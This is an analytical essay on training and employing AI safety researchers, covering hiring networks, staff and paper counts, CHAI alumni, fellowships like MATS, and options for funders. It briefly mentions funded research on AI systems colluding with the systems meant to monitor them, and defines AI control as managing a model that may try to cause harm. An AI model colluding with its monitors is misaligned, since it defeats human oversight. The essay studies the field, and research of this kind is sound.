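Harvard's Department of Social Relations is one of the better-known failures. The sociologist Talcott Parsons and several prominent psychologists and anthropologists founded it in 1946 to unite their disciplines. It met the first three of Frickel and Gross's conditions about as fully as any field could, with high-status founders who were dissatisfied with the existing boundaries, posts at the most famous university in the country and a steady supply of doctoral students. Its graduates did well, but mostly in departments of sociology, anthropology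 and psychology, because few universities created departments of social relations. Sociology left in 1970, and Harvard closed the rest two years later. Rochester's plan for a law school failed even sooner.

A few examples like these can refute a simple rule more easily than they can support one. Public choice shows that a field can start outside the leading departments, and social relations shows that a leading university isn't enough, but neither case shows how likely these outcomes are. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies alone reveal little about the wider conditions behind new movements, and that he would like explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries. Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology* describes such a project, which follows 22 research areas over almost two centuries. Failed fields are hard for any such project to find, because a field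 that never gets its own departments, journals or degrees leaves few records under its name.

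## Who trains and employs AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers, like the graduates of Harvard's Department of Social Relations, have hardly any departments of their own to join, but they can work at companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Many also train outside universities, in fellowships that last a few months. A hiring network that includes only professors would leave out most of these researchers and much of their training.

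### Drawing the network

For AI safety, each point in the network should be an organization of any kind, and each arrow should run from a place that trained someone to the place where that person works now. CHAI's *Our People*, the staff and alumni page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists people with several kinds of arrow:

| Person | Trained at | Works at | On a map of professors |
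|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley (doctorate) | MIT | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | Berkeley (doctorate) | Google DeepMind | No |
| Adam Gleave | Berkeley (doctorate) | FAR AI, a nonprofit he founded | No |
| Alex Turner | CHAI (research fellowship) | Google DeepMind | No |

A faculty census can start from a standard list of departments, but AI safety has no such list, so someone has to decide which people and organizations work on it. One person can also have several arrows in the network. Erdem Biyik, for example, earned his doctorate at Stanford, did a postdoc at Berkeley and became a professor at the University of Southern California (USC). The simplest solution is to keep doctorates, postdocs and fellowships in separate layers, so that a three-month program doesn't count as much as a five-year degree.

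Other researchers have ties to both a company and a university. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Anca Dragan among Google DeepMind's safety researchers, and Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse among Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's directory, *AI Existential Safety Community*, lists them as professors at Berkeley, New York University and Toronto, respectively. A map of professors would show only their university posts, even if they now do most of their research at a company.

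The usual ranking methods also give odd results for companies. Minimum violation ranking would put a company that grants no doctorates below every university that trained any of its staff, just as it put C last in the ten-professor network. That position doesn't measure how good the company's research is or how hard it is to get a job there, so it is safer to rank only the universities and report the other employers separately.

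### Counting the staff

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed 67 active organizations that do technical AI safety research and estimated that they had the equivalent of 604 full-time technical staff. He put the number at about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical projects. Sorting his technical list by type of employer gives these totals:

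| Employer | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies, fellowships and independent researchers | 332 | 55% |

The university total of 131 people covers 16 groups, including a student team of 5 at Harvard. The largest groups are the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 people, David Krueger's group with 15 and David Bau's with 12. Most of the 131 are presumably students and postdocs, so a census of professors would count only a small part of the staff, even at universities.

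Ben, a researcher at CHAI, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. He said that some academics work almost entirely on AI safety without using the label, and that many Chinese groups were missing. He also thought CHAI had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the table. McAleese agreed that his figure was a proxy for the size of the field. He had used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites.

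If all the university groups were as undercounted as CHAI, they would have about 236 people instead of 131, and their share of the field would rise from 22 to 33 percent. One group is a weak basis for this correction, but other lists also suggest that McAleese's table misses many academics. The Future of Life Institute lists 63 faculty members, most of whom do not lead any group in the table. They applied to join, partly for access to funding for their students, so this list is not a complete count either. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names 58 people at 36 institutions. Five are at Berkeley and four at Oxford, while 24 of the institutions have only one.

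Counting everyone connected with a university center would overstate the number of AI safety researchers. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page lists 39 graduate students, many of whom work on robots and aircraft. Of the 39, four work on navigation for the Moon and two give alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as their topic.

The company figures are at least as uncertain. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people at AI companies align models by repeatedly adjusting them in response to their outputs. Adding 500 people to the company total would cut the universities' share to about 12 percent. They belong in the total only if making today's models behave well counts as AI safety research rather than ordinary product development. Arb Research also reports that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies,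 so counting everyone at these companies would be a much larger mistake than leaving some people out.

### Counting the papers

Conference papers make the specialized safety organizations look much less important than the staff count does. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (July 2026) covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model read each title and abstract, and identified 2,328 papers about AI safety:

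| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The analysis then searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a verified link. In 2026, 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers with retrievable text did.

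The analysis calls this decline slight, but it appears larger based on the totals. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a link. Without the 2026 papers, the count is about 450 of 1,350, or a third. The search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, too few to explain the difference.

The 16 percent figure measures ties to a particular community rather than the division of work between universities and everyone else. Some of the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 may have come from companies that aren't on the list, and some of the 150 linked papers probably came from universities, because a grant from a safety funder counts as a link. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, is thanked in 120 papers across all years.

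It probably also understates how much of the field's research that community does. The largest topics were interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs), with 657 papers, and training methods for alignment, with 457. Academics can work on either without considering themselves AI safety researchers. Only 9 papers were about control (getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm). The conferences also leave out reports, blog posts and workshop papers, which make up much of the field's output.

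Which organization comes first depends on how one assigns a paper with authors from several places:

| Counting the organization that led the paper | Counting every affiliation |
|---|---|
| MATS, 48 | Google DeepMind, 107 |
| Mila, 46 | OpenAI, 74 |
| Google DeepMind, 42 | Anthropic, 51 |

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and Mila is a research institute in Montreal. Google DeepMind led fewer than half of the papers its researchers worked on. Company researchers often mentor people elsewhere, so a paper by a MATS fellow with a Google DeepMind mentor could count for MATS in the first column and Google DeepMind in the second.

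The lead in the first column is too small to mean much. Under the rules, a company got credit only if its own authors led a paper, but a fellowship could get credit from an acknowledgment alone. Mila also got credit for some papers that its members had only mentored or co-written.

### Where nine professors trained

CHAI gives both the doctoral university and the employer of nine professors in computing and engineering. Stuart Russell leads CHAI and Hadfield-Menell leads an MIT group, so both run university groups in McAleese's table. The other seven are CHAI professors, former students or former postdocs:

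| Professor | Doctorate from | Works at |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Stanford | Berkeley |
| Serina Chang | Stanford | Berkeley |
| Erdem Biyik | Stanford | USC |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley | MIT |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Berkeley | Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Berkeley | Princeton |
| Anca Dragan | Carnegie Mellon | Berkeley |
| Michael Wellman | MIT | Michigan |
| Karthika Mohan | UCLA | Oregon State |

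Stanford and Berkeley trained six of the nine. The placements in the table also look like a small core and periphery, with six of them within a group of five universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Princeton and Stanford). Two people left the group for Michigan and USC, and nobody who trained outside it got a job in it. Mohan trained and works outside the group.

These nine people are not a complete list or a random sample of AI safety professors. All of them have a connection to one center at Berkeley, so Berkeley was bound to appear often. Several mainly study other subjects, such as robotics or, in Chang's case, public health and human behavior. The jobs that Berkeley's three graduates got at MIT, Stanford and Princeton are somewhat better evidence, because the page didn't list people only if they worked at a famous university. But computer science as a whole is concentrated in a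 few universities, so these placements could reflect that wider field rather than anything particular to AI safety.

Nine arrows are also too few for a ranking. Minimum violation ranking would put Stanford above Berkeley because Stanford placed two people at Berkeley and hired one from it. If Chang had taken a job elsewhere, the two universities would tie.

The table includes two academic generations. Sadigh finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and later supervised Biyik's at Stanford. Biyik then did a postdoc at Berkeley before taking his post at USC. Berkeley therefore influenced his career twice, but a faculty network would connect him only to Stanford.

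### What CHAI's doctoral students did next

CHAI opened in 2016, which makes it one of the older university groups in the field. Its page lists 15 former doctoral students and their jobs, though some of the entries are several years old. Three are professors (Hadfield-Menell, Sadigh and Fisac), seven work at companies and five at nonprofits. Two of its former postdocs, Mohan and Biyik, are also professors.

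Three out of 15 is 20 percent, somewhat above the 12 to 14 percent of graduates in mathematics and computing who became professors within five years, according to Hong, Liu and Ni. The difference could easily be chance, because one professor more or fewer would change CHAI's rate by about seven percentage points. The three professors have the earliest start dates on the page, and all of them began their doctorates before CHAI opened. Several of the others finished between 2022 and 2024, so they may still become professors. Later students may also have had attractive jobs available outside universities that hardly existed for the first three.

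Some of those who left academia now run organizations that employ other researchers. Gleave founded FAR AI, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. McAleese attributes 20 technical staff to these two nonprofits, twice as many as to CHAI. A count of professors trained at CHAI would exclude both men, although each has probably done more to create jobs in the field than a typical new professor does.

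### Where new AI doctorates go

Almost two-thirds of people with new AI doctorates go into industry. The table compares figures for 2024 from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) with those for all computing graduates in 2025, from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*:

| First job | AI doctorates, US and Canada, 2024 | All computing doctorates, US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
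| Industry | 288 (63%) | 935 (62%) |
| Academia | 145 (32%) | 488 (32%) |
| Government | 9 (2%) | 44 (3%) |
| Other or unemployed | 17 (4%) | 48 (3%) |

Both columns come from the association's yearly survey of departments and leave out people whose jobs the departments did not know. In 2025 these people made up more than a quarter of the American computing graduates. The text of the AI Index gives the industry share as 65 percent instead of 63, apparently because it leaves out the last row.

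The number of new AI doctorates with jobs in one of the three sectors rose by 80 between 2022 and 2024, and academia accounted for 66 of the increase. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea that AI experts are abandoning universities. But the shift may already have ended. The Computing Research Association found that, among computing graduates of 63 departments that report every year, academia's share peaked at 40 percent in 2024 and fell to 33 percent in 2025.

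"Academia" here includes postdocs and other temporary posts, and neither source reports how many graduates became professors. If AI graduates become professors at the 12 to 14 percent rate for mathematics and computing, 55 to 64 of the 459 people in the first column will be professors within five years, and only some of them will work on AI safety.

The rate may be lower for people graduating now. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that computer science doctorates rose by 16 percent in a year while the number of assistant professors fell by 7 percent. The numbers of associate and full professors fell too.

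By a rough calculation, such departments can hire only a small share of their graduates. The median program awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, which over a 30-year career comes to 13 or 14 new doctorates for every post that opens. If the number of posts stayed constant and only these graduates competed for them, about 7 percent would get one. Some of the rest could become professors at colleges that do not grant doctorates, or in other fields.

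### Fellowships and companies as trainers

Fellowships now train many people for AI safety research, much faster than doctoral programs do. MATS reported that 446 fellows had taken part in four years, with more than 100 mentors. Its main program lasted 12 weeks in the summer of 2026, and MATS then added an autumn program so that it could run three a year.

At 12 weeks each, 446 fellowships add up to about 103 years of training, though some fellows stay for an extension. That is roughly the length of 20 five-year doctorates. Counts of fellows and doctoral graduates therefore represent very different amounts of training per person.

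Companies also train people directly. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a research project with a mentor from the company, and they don't need a doctorate or earlier experience in machine learning. More than 35 percent of fellows from past groups later joined Anthropic full-time. If that share held for all 200, at least 70 would join, compared with McAleese's 2025 figure of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic.

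In a hiring network, fellows whom Anthropic hires would count as self-hires, and their rate would be at least three times the roughly 11 percent at American universities. A high rate is less surprising at a company, which can use a fellowship as a long job interview. It also means that Anthropic's program supplies fewer researchers to other employers than its total number of fellows suggests.

Most fellows seem to stay in AI safety. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work on AI safety or security and around 10 percent have co-founded an organization. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found a similar share still in AI safety. Most of those still in the field worked at nonprofits. About 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

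Clay warns that he judged quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work. He also relied on people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field may be less likely to list one. Neither his figure nor MATS's shows how many fellows would have entered AI safety without the fellowship.

Clay also recorded who had done more than one fellowship, which makes it possible to map moves between programs:

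| Fellowship | Alumni in the data | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 | 15 |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 | 12 |
| ERA | 84 | 8 | 17 |

More people came to MATS from other fellowships than left it for another, while ERA sent more people to other fellowships than it received. Clay interprets this as a sign that people do ERA earlier in their careers. Ranking fellowships by the method used for universities in faculty hiring networks would put ERA above MATS. That is probably backwards, since people usually do a second fellowship to improve their position. Moves between fellowships are more like professors' mid-career moves, which count in favor of the university that gains the professor.

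A fellowship can also lead to a doctorate. MATS followed up 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension in 2024. By December of that year, 22 percent were pursuing a doctorate, 33 percent were doing independent research and 17 percent had not found a job. The network should record the date of each arrow, because a person who does a fellowship in 2024 and finishes a doctorate in 2030 could still become a professor.

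## Deciding which groups to fund to staff AI safety

The main ways for a funder or university to increase the number of AI safety researchers are to pay for doctoral places in departments that already produce many future professors, create posts in middle-ranked departments, offer grants that draw current professors into the field, or support training outside universities.

| Option | Time to first results | Signs of failure |
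|---|---|---|
| Doctoral places in leading departments | 5 years to the first graduates | Students change subject during the doctorate or leave the field after it |
| New posts in middle-ranked departments | A year or more to hire, then 5 years to the first graduates | The new professor works on something else or soon leaves |
| Grants to sitting professors | 1 to 2 years to the first papers, 5 to the first graduates | Papers mention safety but the research is the same as before, or it stops when the money does |
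| Training outside universities | 3 months to a year | People can't find jobs afterwards, or few of them can lead a project |

The hardest failure to notice is paying for something that would have happened anyway. A student with a fellowship might write a good thesis on AI safety and get a job in the field, but might have done the same with money from the department. A funder can get some idea of how often this happens by tracking the applicants it narrowly turned down. If most of them also end up in AI safety, the fellowships changed little.

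### Doctoral places in leading departments

Departments that place many professors have experienced advisers, and other universities already hire their graduates. A student who learns AI safety there has a better chance than most of teaching it at another university. But the typical professor trains 2.4 times fewer future professors than their adviser did, so few of these students will build a group that trains as many professors as the one they came from.

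The Future of Life Institute has offered doctoral fellowships that cover tuition and fees for five years, plus a stipend of $40,000 a year and a total of $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. Excluding tuition and fees, that comes to $210,000 per student. The institute is not accepting applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and it has not said when it will decide.

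There is no shortage of applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems interact with one another and with people. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35 percent more than the year before, for 14 fellowships. Some of the 226 unsuccessful applicants probably found funding elsewhere, so that number overstates the unmet need.

Supervisors may be harder to find. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* describes Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, as supervising seven doctoral students. A program that adds ten students a year would have 50 enrolled after five years, enough to fill seven groups of that size. McAleese counted only 16 university groups in the whole field in 2025. A large fellowship program would therefore have to send many of its students to professors who are new to the subject,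 or first pay to bring in more professors.

### How much placement and delay matter

A simple calculation shows how many people with doctorates such a program might bring into AI safety work, including students of its own graduates.

| Assumption | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New students each year | 10 | Chosen for illustration |
| Length of a doctorate | 5 years | The period that the Future of Life Institute's fellowships cover |
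| Graduates who stay in AI safety | 70% | A guess |
| Share of those who become professors | 1 in 7 (14%) | Top of the range for mathematics and computing graduates within five years |
| Delay between a professor's own doctorate and their first student's | 10 years | About 5 to get a tenure-track post and 5 for the student |
| Doctoral students each professor then graduates | 1 a year | Between the median computing department (0.45) and Krueger's estimate for himself (about 2) |

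In this model, everyone finishes on time, and 70 percent of the professors' own students also stay in the subject. Of each year's ten students, seven become AI safety researchers, and one of those seven becomes a professor.

The first students graduate in year 5. Six groups have finished by year 10, adding 42 researchers, and 16 groups have finished by year 20, adding 112 in all. The program's new professors graduate their first student in year 15, and by year 20 they have graduated 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 students. About 15 of those stay in the field, which brings the total to about 127.

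| Change to one assumption | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 42 | 127 |
| Placement rate doubles to 29% | 7 | 42 | 141 |
| Placement rate halves to 7% | 7 | 42 | 119 |
| Delay falls to 8 years | 7 | 42 | 137 |
| Delay rises to 12 years | 7 | 42 | 119 |
| Share who stay rises to 80% | 8 | 48 | 147 |

Over 5 or 10 years, neither the placement rate nor the delay matters, because no new professor's students have graduated by then. Over 20 years, doubling the placement rate adds slightly more researchers than shortening the delay by two years, and slightly fewer than shortening it by three. Shortening the delay is probably more realistic. Purdue CS's *Eleven Tips for Choosing Academia as a Career* quotes an older estimate that fewer than 20 percent of new computing doctorates took tenure-track posts in the United States, so a placement rate of 29 percent would be exceptional.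 A funder could shorten the delay by helping new professors pay for students in their first year.

Keeping people in AI safety matters more than either. Raising the share who stay from 70 to 80 percent adds about 20 researchers by year 20 and also helps in the first ten years. A department that places many professors is therefore a poor choice to fund if its students tend to move into other parts of machine learning.

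The model leaves out graduates who train others without becoming professors. Krueger estimates that someone in industry can produce about three new researchers in five years. If each year's six other graduates began training people at this rate two years after their doctorates, they would have trained about 22 people by year 10, before any of the new professors had graduated a student. Those people would have less training than a doctorate provides, and Krueger's estimate is a quick one. Still, the result makes the placement rate look even less important in a field with so many jobs outside universities.

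All the totals assume that nobody would have entered the field without the program. If half the students would have entered it anyway, the program's contribution is half as large.

### New posts in middle-ranked departments

When a department with nobody working on AI safety hires a professor to work on it, graduate students gain an adviser and undergraduates gain a course. The field also becomes less dependent on a few places. But much depends on whom the department hires and what that person decides to study.

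The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed endowed professorships in a comment on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay in favor of making AI safety a respected academic field. If a donor endows a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks), Byrnes suspects that the university will spend the money on whatever its professors would have done anyway, and add "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. He would find it easier to judge a specific project led by a named professor, such as Stuart Russell, because a funder can compare it with projects outside universities.

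Endowed chairs do not always create new posts. Cropp (2026), in *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI*, describes a donor who promised Penn State $3 million from his estate, plus $250,000 over five years so that the business school could fill the chair early. The chair went to Mish Velikov, an associate professor of finance, which suited the donor because he wanted to support the school's existing research. A donor who wanted one more AI safety professor would have to make the new post a condition of the gift. Even then, $3 million yields $120,000 a year if the endowment pays out 4 percent, which might cover a salary but not a research group.

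By comparison, ten of the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowships cost $2.1 million plus tuition and, by this calculation, produce one professor and six other researchers. The professor starts much later than one hired through a funded chair, but a university pays the salary. Many of these professors would fill existing posts, whereas a well-designed chair adds a new post.

Some researchers who want more AI safety professors recommend rich universities whose computer science departments are weaker than their other departments. Such a university has strong undergraduates and often good mathematicians, and it may be about to expand in computing. A lone AI safety professor there would have little competition for interested students and might influence later hires. Rochester's political science department rose from a somewhat similar position.

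The usual objection is that the best doctoral students go elsewhere, so a professor at such a university has strong undergraduates but struggles to build a research group. This may be less of a problem in AI safety than in other subjects, since some students choose a university for a particular person who works on it there. Even so, in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), which explains why he chose a university over a company, Krueger says he was prepared to move anywhere in the world but that his cut-off was somewhere between the top 50 and top 100 universities.

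Rice University may offer funders an opportunity. According to *Rice University Launches Universitywide AI Initiative With 75 Faculty Hires* (2026), it plans to hire 75 professors across disciplines and wants to be a leader in "responsible AI," but it hasn't announced how many, if any, will work on safety. Since Rice has already committed to paying the salaries, an outside funder could offer to pay for the first few students of anyone Rice hires in AI safety. That would be much cheaper than endowing a chair, and the funder could wait to see whom Rice hired.

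### Grants to sitting professors

An existing professor can recruit a student this year, and that student could graduate ten years before the first student of a professor trained through a new fellowship program. Existing professors also bring skills from other subjects, as the first computer scientists did from mathematics. Most large funding programs for AI safety in universities now support existing professors.

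Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each. The recipients include Yoshua Bengio at Mila, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. Daniel Kang and Bo Li lead two more projects at Illinois (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). The program also offers computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. It aims partly to use academic expertise that the field has neglected, such as that of Narayanan, who is best known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

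Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) spends more. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it planned to give roughly $40 million in five months, from small grants for model access to funding for new research organizations. It encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and said that many researchers had recently switched into safety and done useful work. Because it often funded that research, its opinion is only weak evidence that such grants succeed. Coefficient Giving also gave $12 million to Adam Gleave's nonprofit, FAR AI, to pass on to academics and independent researchers. FAR AI's *Grantmaking* page lists Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley among the recipients.

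Some of this money goes to universities outside the small group leading computer science. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from Ohio State's data analytics institute, lists a $500,000 grant from Schmidt Sciences to Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin for AI safety and $92,364 to Sachin Kumar for the safety of language models in use. Ohio State professors have also received more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for work on topics such as AI systems that collude with the systems meant to monitor them. These grants total about $1.4 million and did not require a new post or center.

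Governments also fund this work. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, started in 2025 with more than £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that contributes to it. The fund also offers up to £5 million in cloud computing, which meets a need that ordinary cash grants are too small to cover.

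Many grants are too short to support a student through a doctorate. A joint call described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* funds projects of one to two years, less than half the length of a doctorate. A professor who uses such a grant to take on a student has to find other money for the remaining years, and the student may have to change subject to get it. In the same call, Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, the share that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 10 percent of its grants. This leaves more money for research but gives universities less reason to encourage their professors to apply.

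The main risk is that professors will relabel their existing work. A professor who studies how image classifiers respond to small distortions can describe that work as AI safety, sometimes reasonably, and take the grant without changing anything. Two or three years after a grant ends, a funder could check whether the professor still publishes on AI safety and what topics the professor's students chose for their theses.

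### Training outside universities

Fellowships and jobs at companies are the quickest way to add people. If a one-year program took ten people a year and 70 percent stayed in AI safety, it would supply 35 researchers in five years, compared with 7 from the doctoral program. *AI safety researcher career review* describes Daniel, who got a job in AI safety after preparing for six weeks, while a doctorate might have taken him six years. But his is only one case, and such profiles leave out people who prepared just as long and didn't get a job.

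*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral program in AI safety, gives arguments other than speed. It says that researchers at companies find out sooner which problems are urgent and can put their solutions into use, while most academic papers have no effect outside academia. Doctoral students also wait months to learn whether an idea worked, and may see their supervisor once a week. However, the essay also says that doctoral programs are often easier to get into than AI safety organizations.

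Funders have a good reason to pay for doctoral places. A student who wants to work on AI safety may take a place from someone who would have studied something else, in which case the field gains a researcher. By contrast, if a safety organization turned the same person down, it would hire someone else who wanted to work on safety.

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave (2024) argues that the field lacks research leads, people who can devise a research program and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. He thinks a doctorate usually teaches this much better than independent research or an engineering job does. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see at once that it leads nowhere. In *AI safety technical research career review*, 80,000 Hours similarly says that a doctorate from one of the top ten machine learning programs puts someone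 on track to become a research lead.

Gleave's own career fits his argument. He was a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy listed him in the 2022 class of its AI fellowship, and the organization he founded now gives grants to other researchers. But a student already in the fifth year would probably have finished the doctorate without the fellowship.

More short programs would help only if people could find mentors during them and jobs afterwards. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Some of the people MATS turns away would do well in a doctoral program, so a funder could offer to support those who get into a suitable one.

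### Relying on a few universities

If a few departments train most of AI safety's professors, the problems that interest their advisers could dominate the field. The closest evidence is about companies and nonprofits around San Francisco and in London, rather than university departments. Transformer, an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers and grantmakers there rely on people they already know and often live and work together, and that research concentrates on a few topics.

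Outside money can narrow what universities study as well as broaden it. The main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in the topic "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Some language researchers complain that newcomers rediscover methods that already exist. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisers had also drawn some of their colleagues into the topic.

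Selection procedures can add to this. FAR AI says it can consider only researchers whom established experts nominate, because it has too few people to evaluate applications. Nominations save time, but they favor people the experts have met. Awards can also cluster by university. Schmidt Sciences gives AI2050 fellowships for research on AI's long-term benefits and problems, a broader subject than safety. The 28 academics in the 2025 group shared more than $18 million (Oxford Sparks, *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*, 2025). The 2026 group includes 22 early-career fellows, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and three of them are at Carnegie Mellon (Kohlhaas, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, 2026).

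Supporters of leading departments can reply that a subject spreads fastest from places whose graduates get jobs everywhere. In the simulation by Morgan and colleagues, ideas from the middle of the hierarchy had to be several times better to spread as far as ideas from the top. If the aim is for 50 departments to teach AI safety, Berkeley is a better place to start than a university that has placed three professors in 20 years.

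But the same network would spread a poor choice of problems just as quickly. The number of universities is only a rough guide to how varied the research is. Five professors at Berkeley and Stanford who disagree about what makes AI dangerous could train a more varied group of students than ten professors at ten universities who all do mechanistic interpretability. A funder worried that research is too narrow can choose advisers with different approaches and then compare their students' thesis topics. It would need to include some middle-ranked departments if people with unusual approaches work mainly there.

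### How much of the field academia can supply

In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), Lang, then a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted that academia's share of AI safety research would grow. He argued that most people who want to do research are already in universities, and that most new funders would support academic research because that is the normal thing to do. His modest evidence was that one member of the Amsterdam faculty wanted to design a course that covered AI safety and four others had started to read about it. He urged the field to publish its main ideas where academics would see them, and grantmakers to consider supporting work that universities would neglect.

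Several people who replied expected academics to choose problems that lead quickly to publications. One predicted more interest in interpretability and in robustness (making models behave well when someone tries to trick them) than in alignment itself. Another thought that only about 0.05 percent of academic safety research would be critical, but that even this could matter because academia is so large. The same person advised safety funders not to fund projects that could get an ordinary academic grant.

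Safety research has grown at the main machine learning conferences, and a large share of those papers have no link to the specialized safety organizations. Both facts support Lang. The people who replied to Lang were also partly right, since interpretability was the largest topic at those conferences and hardly any papers were about control. But training methods for alignment came second, which is more than they would have expected. Lang's advice therefore still makes sense. Funders could leave more of interpretability to ordinary grants and pay for students in control, where few advisers work.

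Byrnes would like to persuade more professors to work on AI safety, but he doubts that people already in the field should move to universities. He thinks most people would get more done at a nonprofit than as a graduate student or professor. He points out that much of the progress on mechanistic interpretability came from companies, even though its problems were well defined enough for academics to work on. Another participant in the discussion replied that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions.

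Krueger made the opposite choice, mainly because he thought he could train more people as an academic, about ten new researchers in five years compared with three in industry. The ten presumably include current students, since a new professor has hardly any doctoral graduates after five years. He also valued tenure because it would let him criticize AI companies openly, and he admitted to more personal reasons, such as not liking to code or have a boss. He acknowledged that companies offer more resources and a chance to influence how they build and release powerful systems.

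One reply to Krueger argued that good research brings in more people than mentoring does, because the research gives them problems to work on and they can get mentorship from an ordinary doctoral program. If so, funders should care less about how many students a professor has and more about whether the group's papers start new lines of work.

### When AI progress is fast

Krueger thought the choice depended mostly on how soon very capable AI would arrive. For someone starting a tenure-track job, he expected academia to look clearly better if AI took longer than some threshold between 5 and 10 years. He agreed that the threshold would be more like 10 to 15 years for someone starting a doctorate, or 2037 to 2042 for a student who starts in 2027. Gleave's estimate is more favorable to doctorates because he counts the graduate's own research as well as the people they train. He thinks a doctorate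 looks much stronger if very capable AI is ten years away, since the graduate would still have about five years to work as a research lead.

A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made by 2032 has little reason to start a doctoral program for the sake of its graduates. The students might still do useful work before they finish, so it would make sense to judge funding for doctoral places as research grants. Short fellowships and grants to sitting professors suit this timeline better, but even they can be slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in most other fields.

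Academics also rarely have full access to the newest models or enough computing power to train large ones. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student describes often giving up on experiments for this reason. Some work, including much of interpretability, is still practical on smaller models, and researchers can test the behavior of large models without training them. A Future of Life Institute fellowship includes $10,000 for expenses, or $2,000 a year, so students who need more computing power than that can buy depend on programs that provide it separately.

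AI may also take over some of the work that doctoral students do now. If a student mainly learns to run experiments, AI could be doing this faster and more cheaply by the time they graduate. Judging which experiments are worth running may remain useful for longer, and Gleave expects a doctorate to teach this skill.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that students can leave a five-year doctorate early if something more important comes up, although this may upset their advisers. Funders could make leaving easier by continuing to support fellows who spend a year at a company or government institute and letting them return afterwards.
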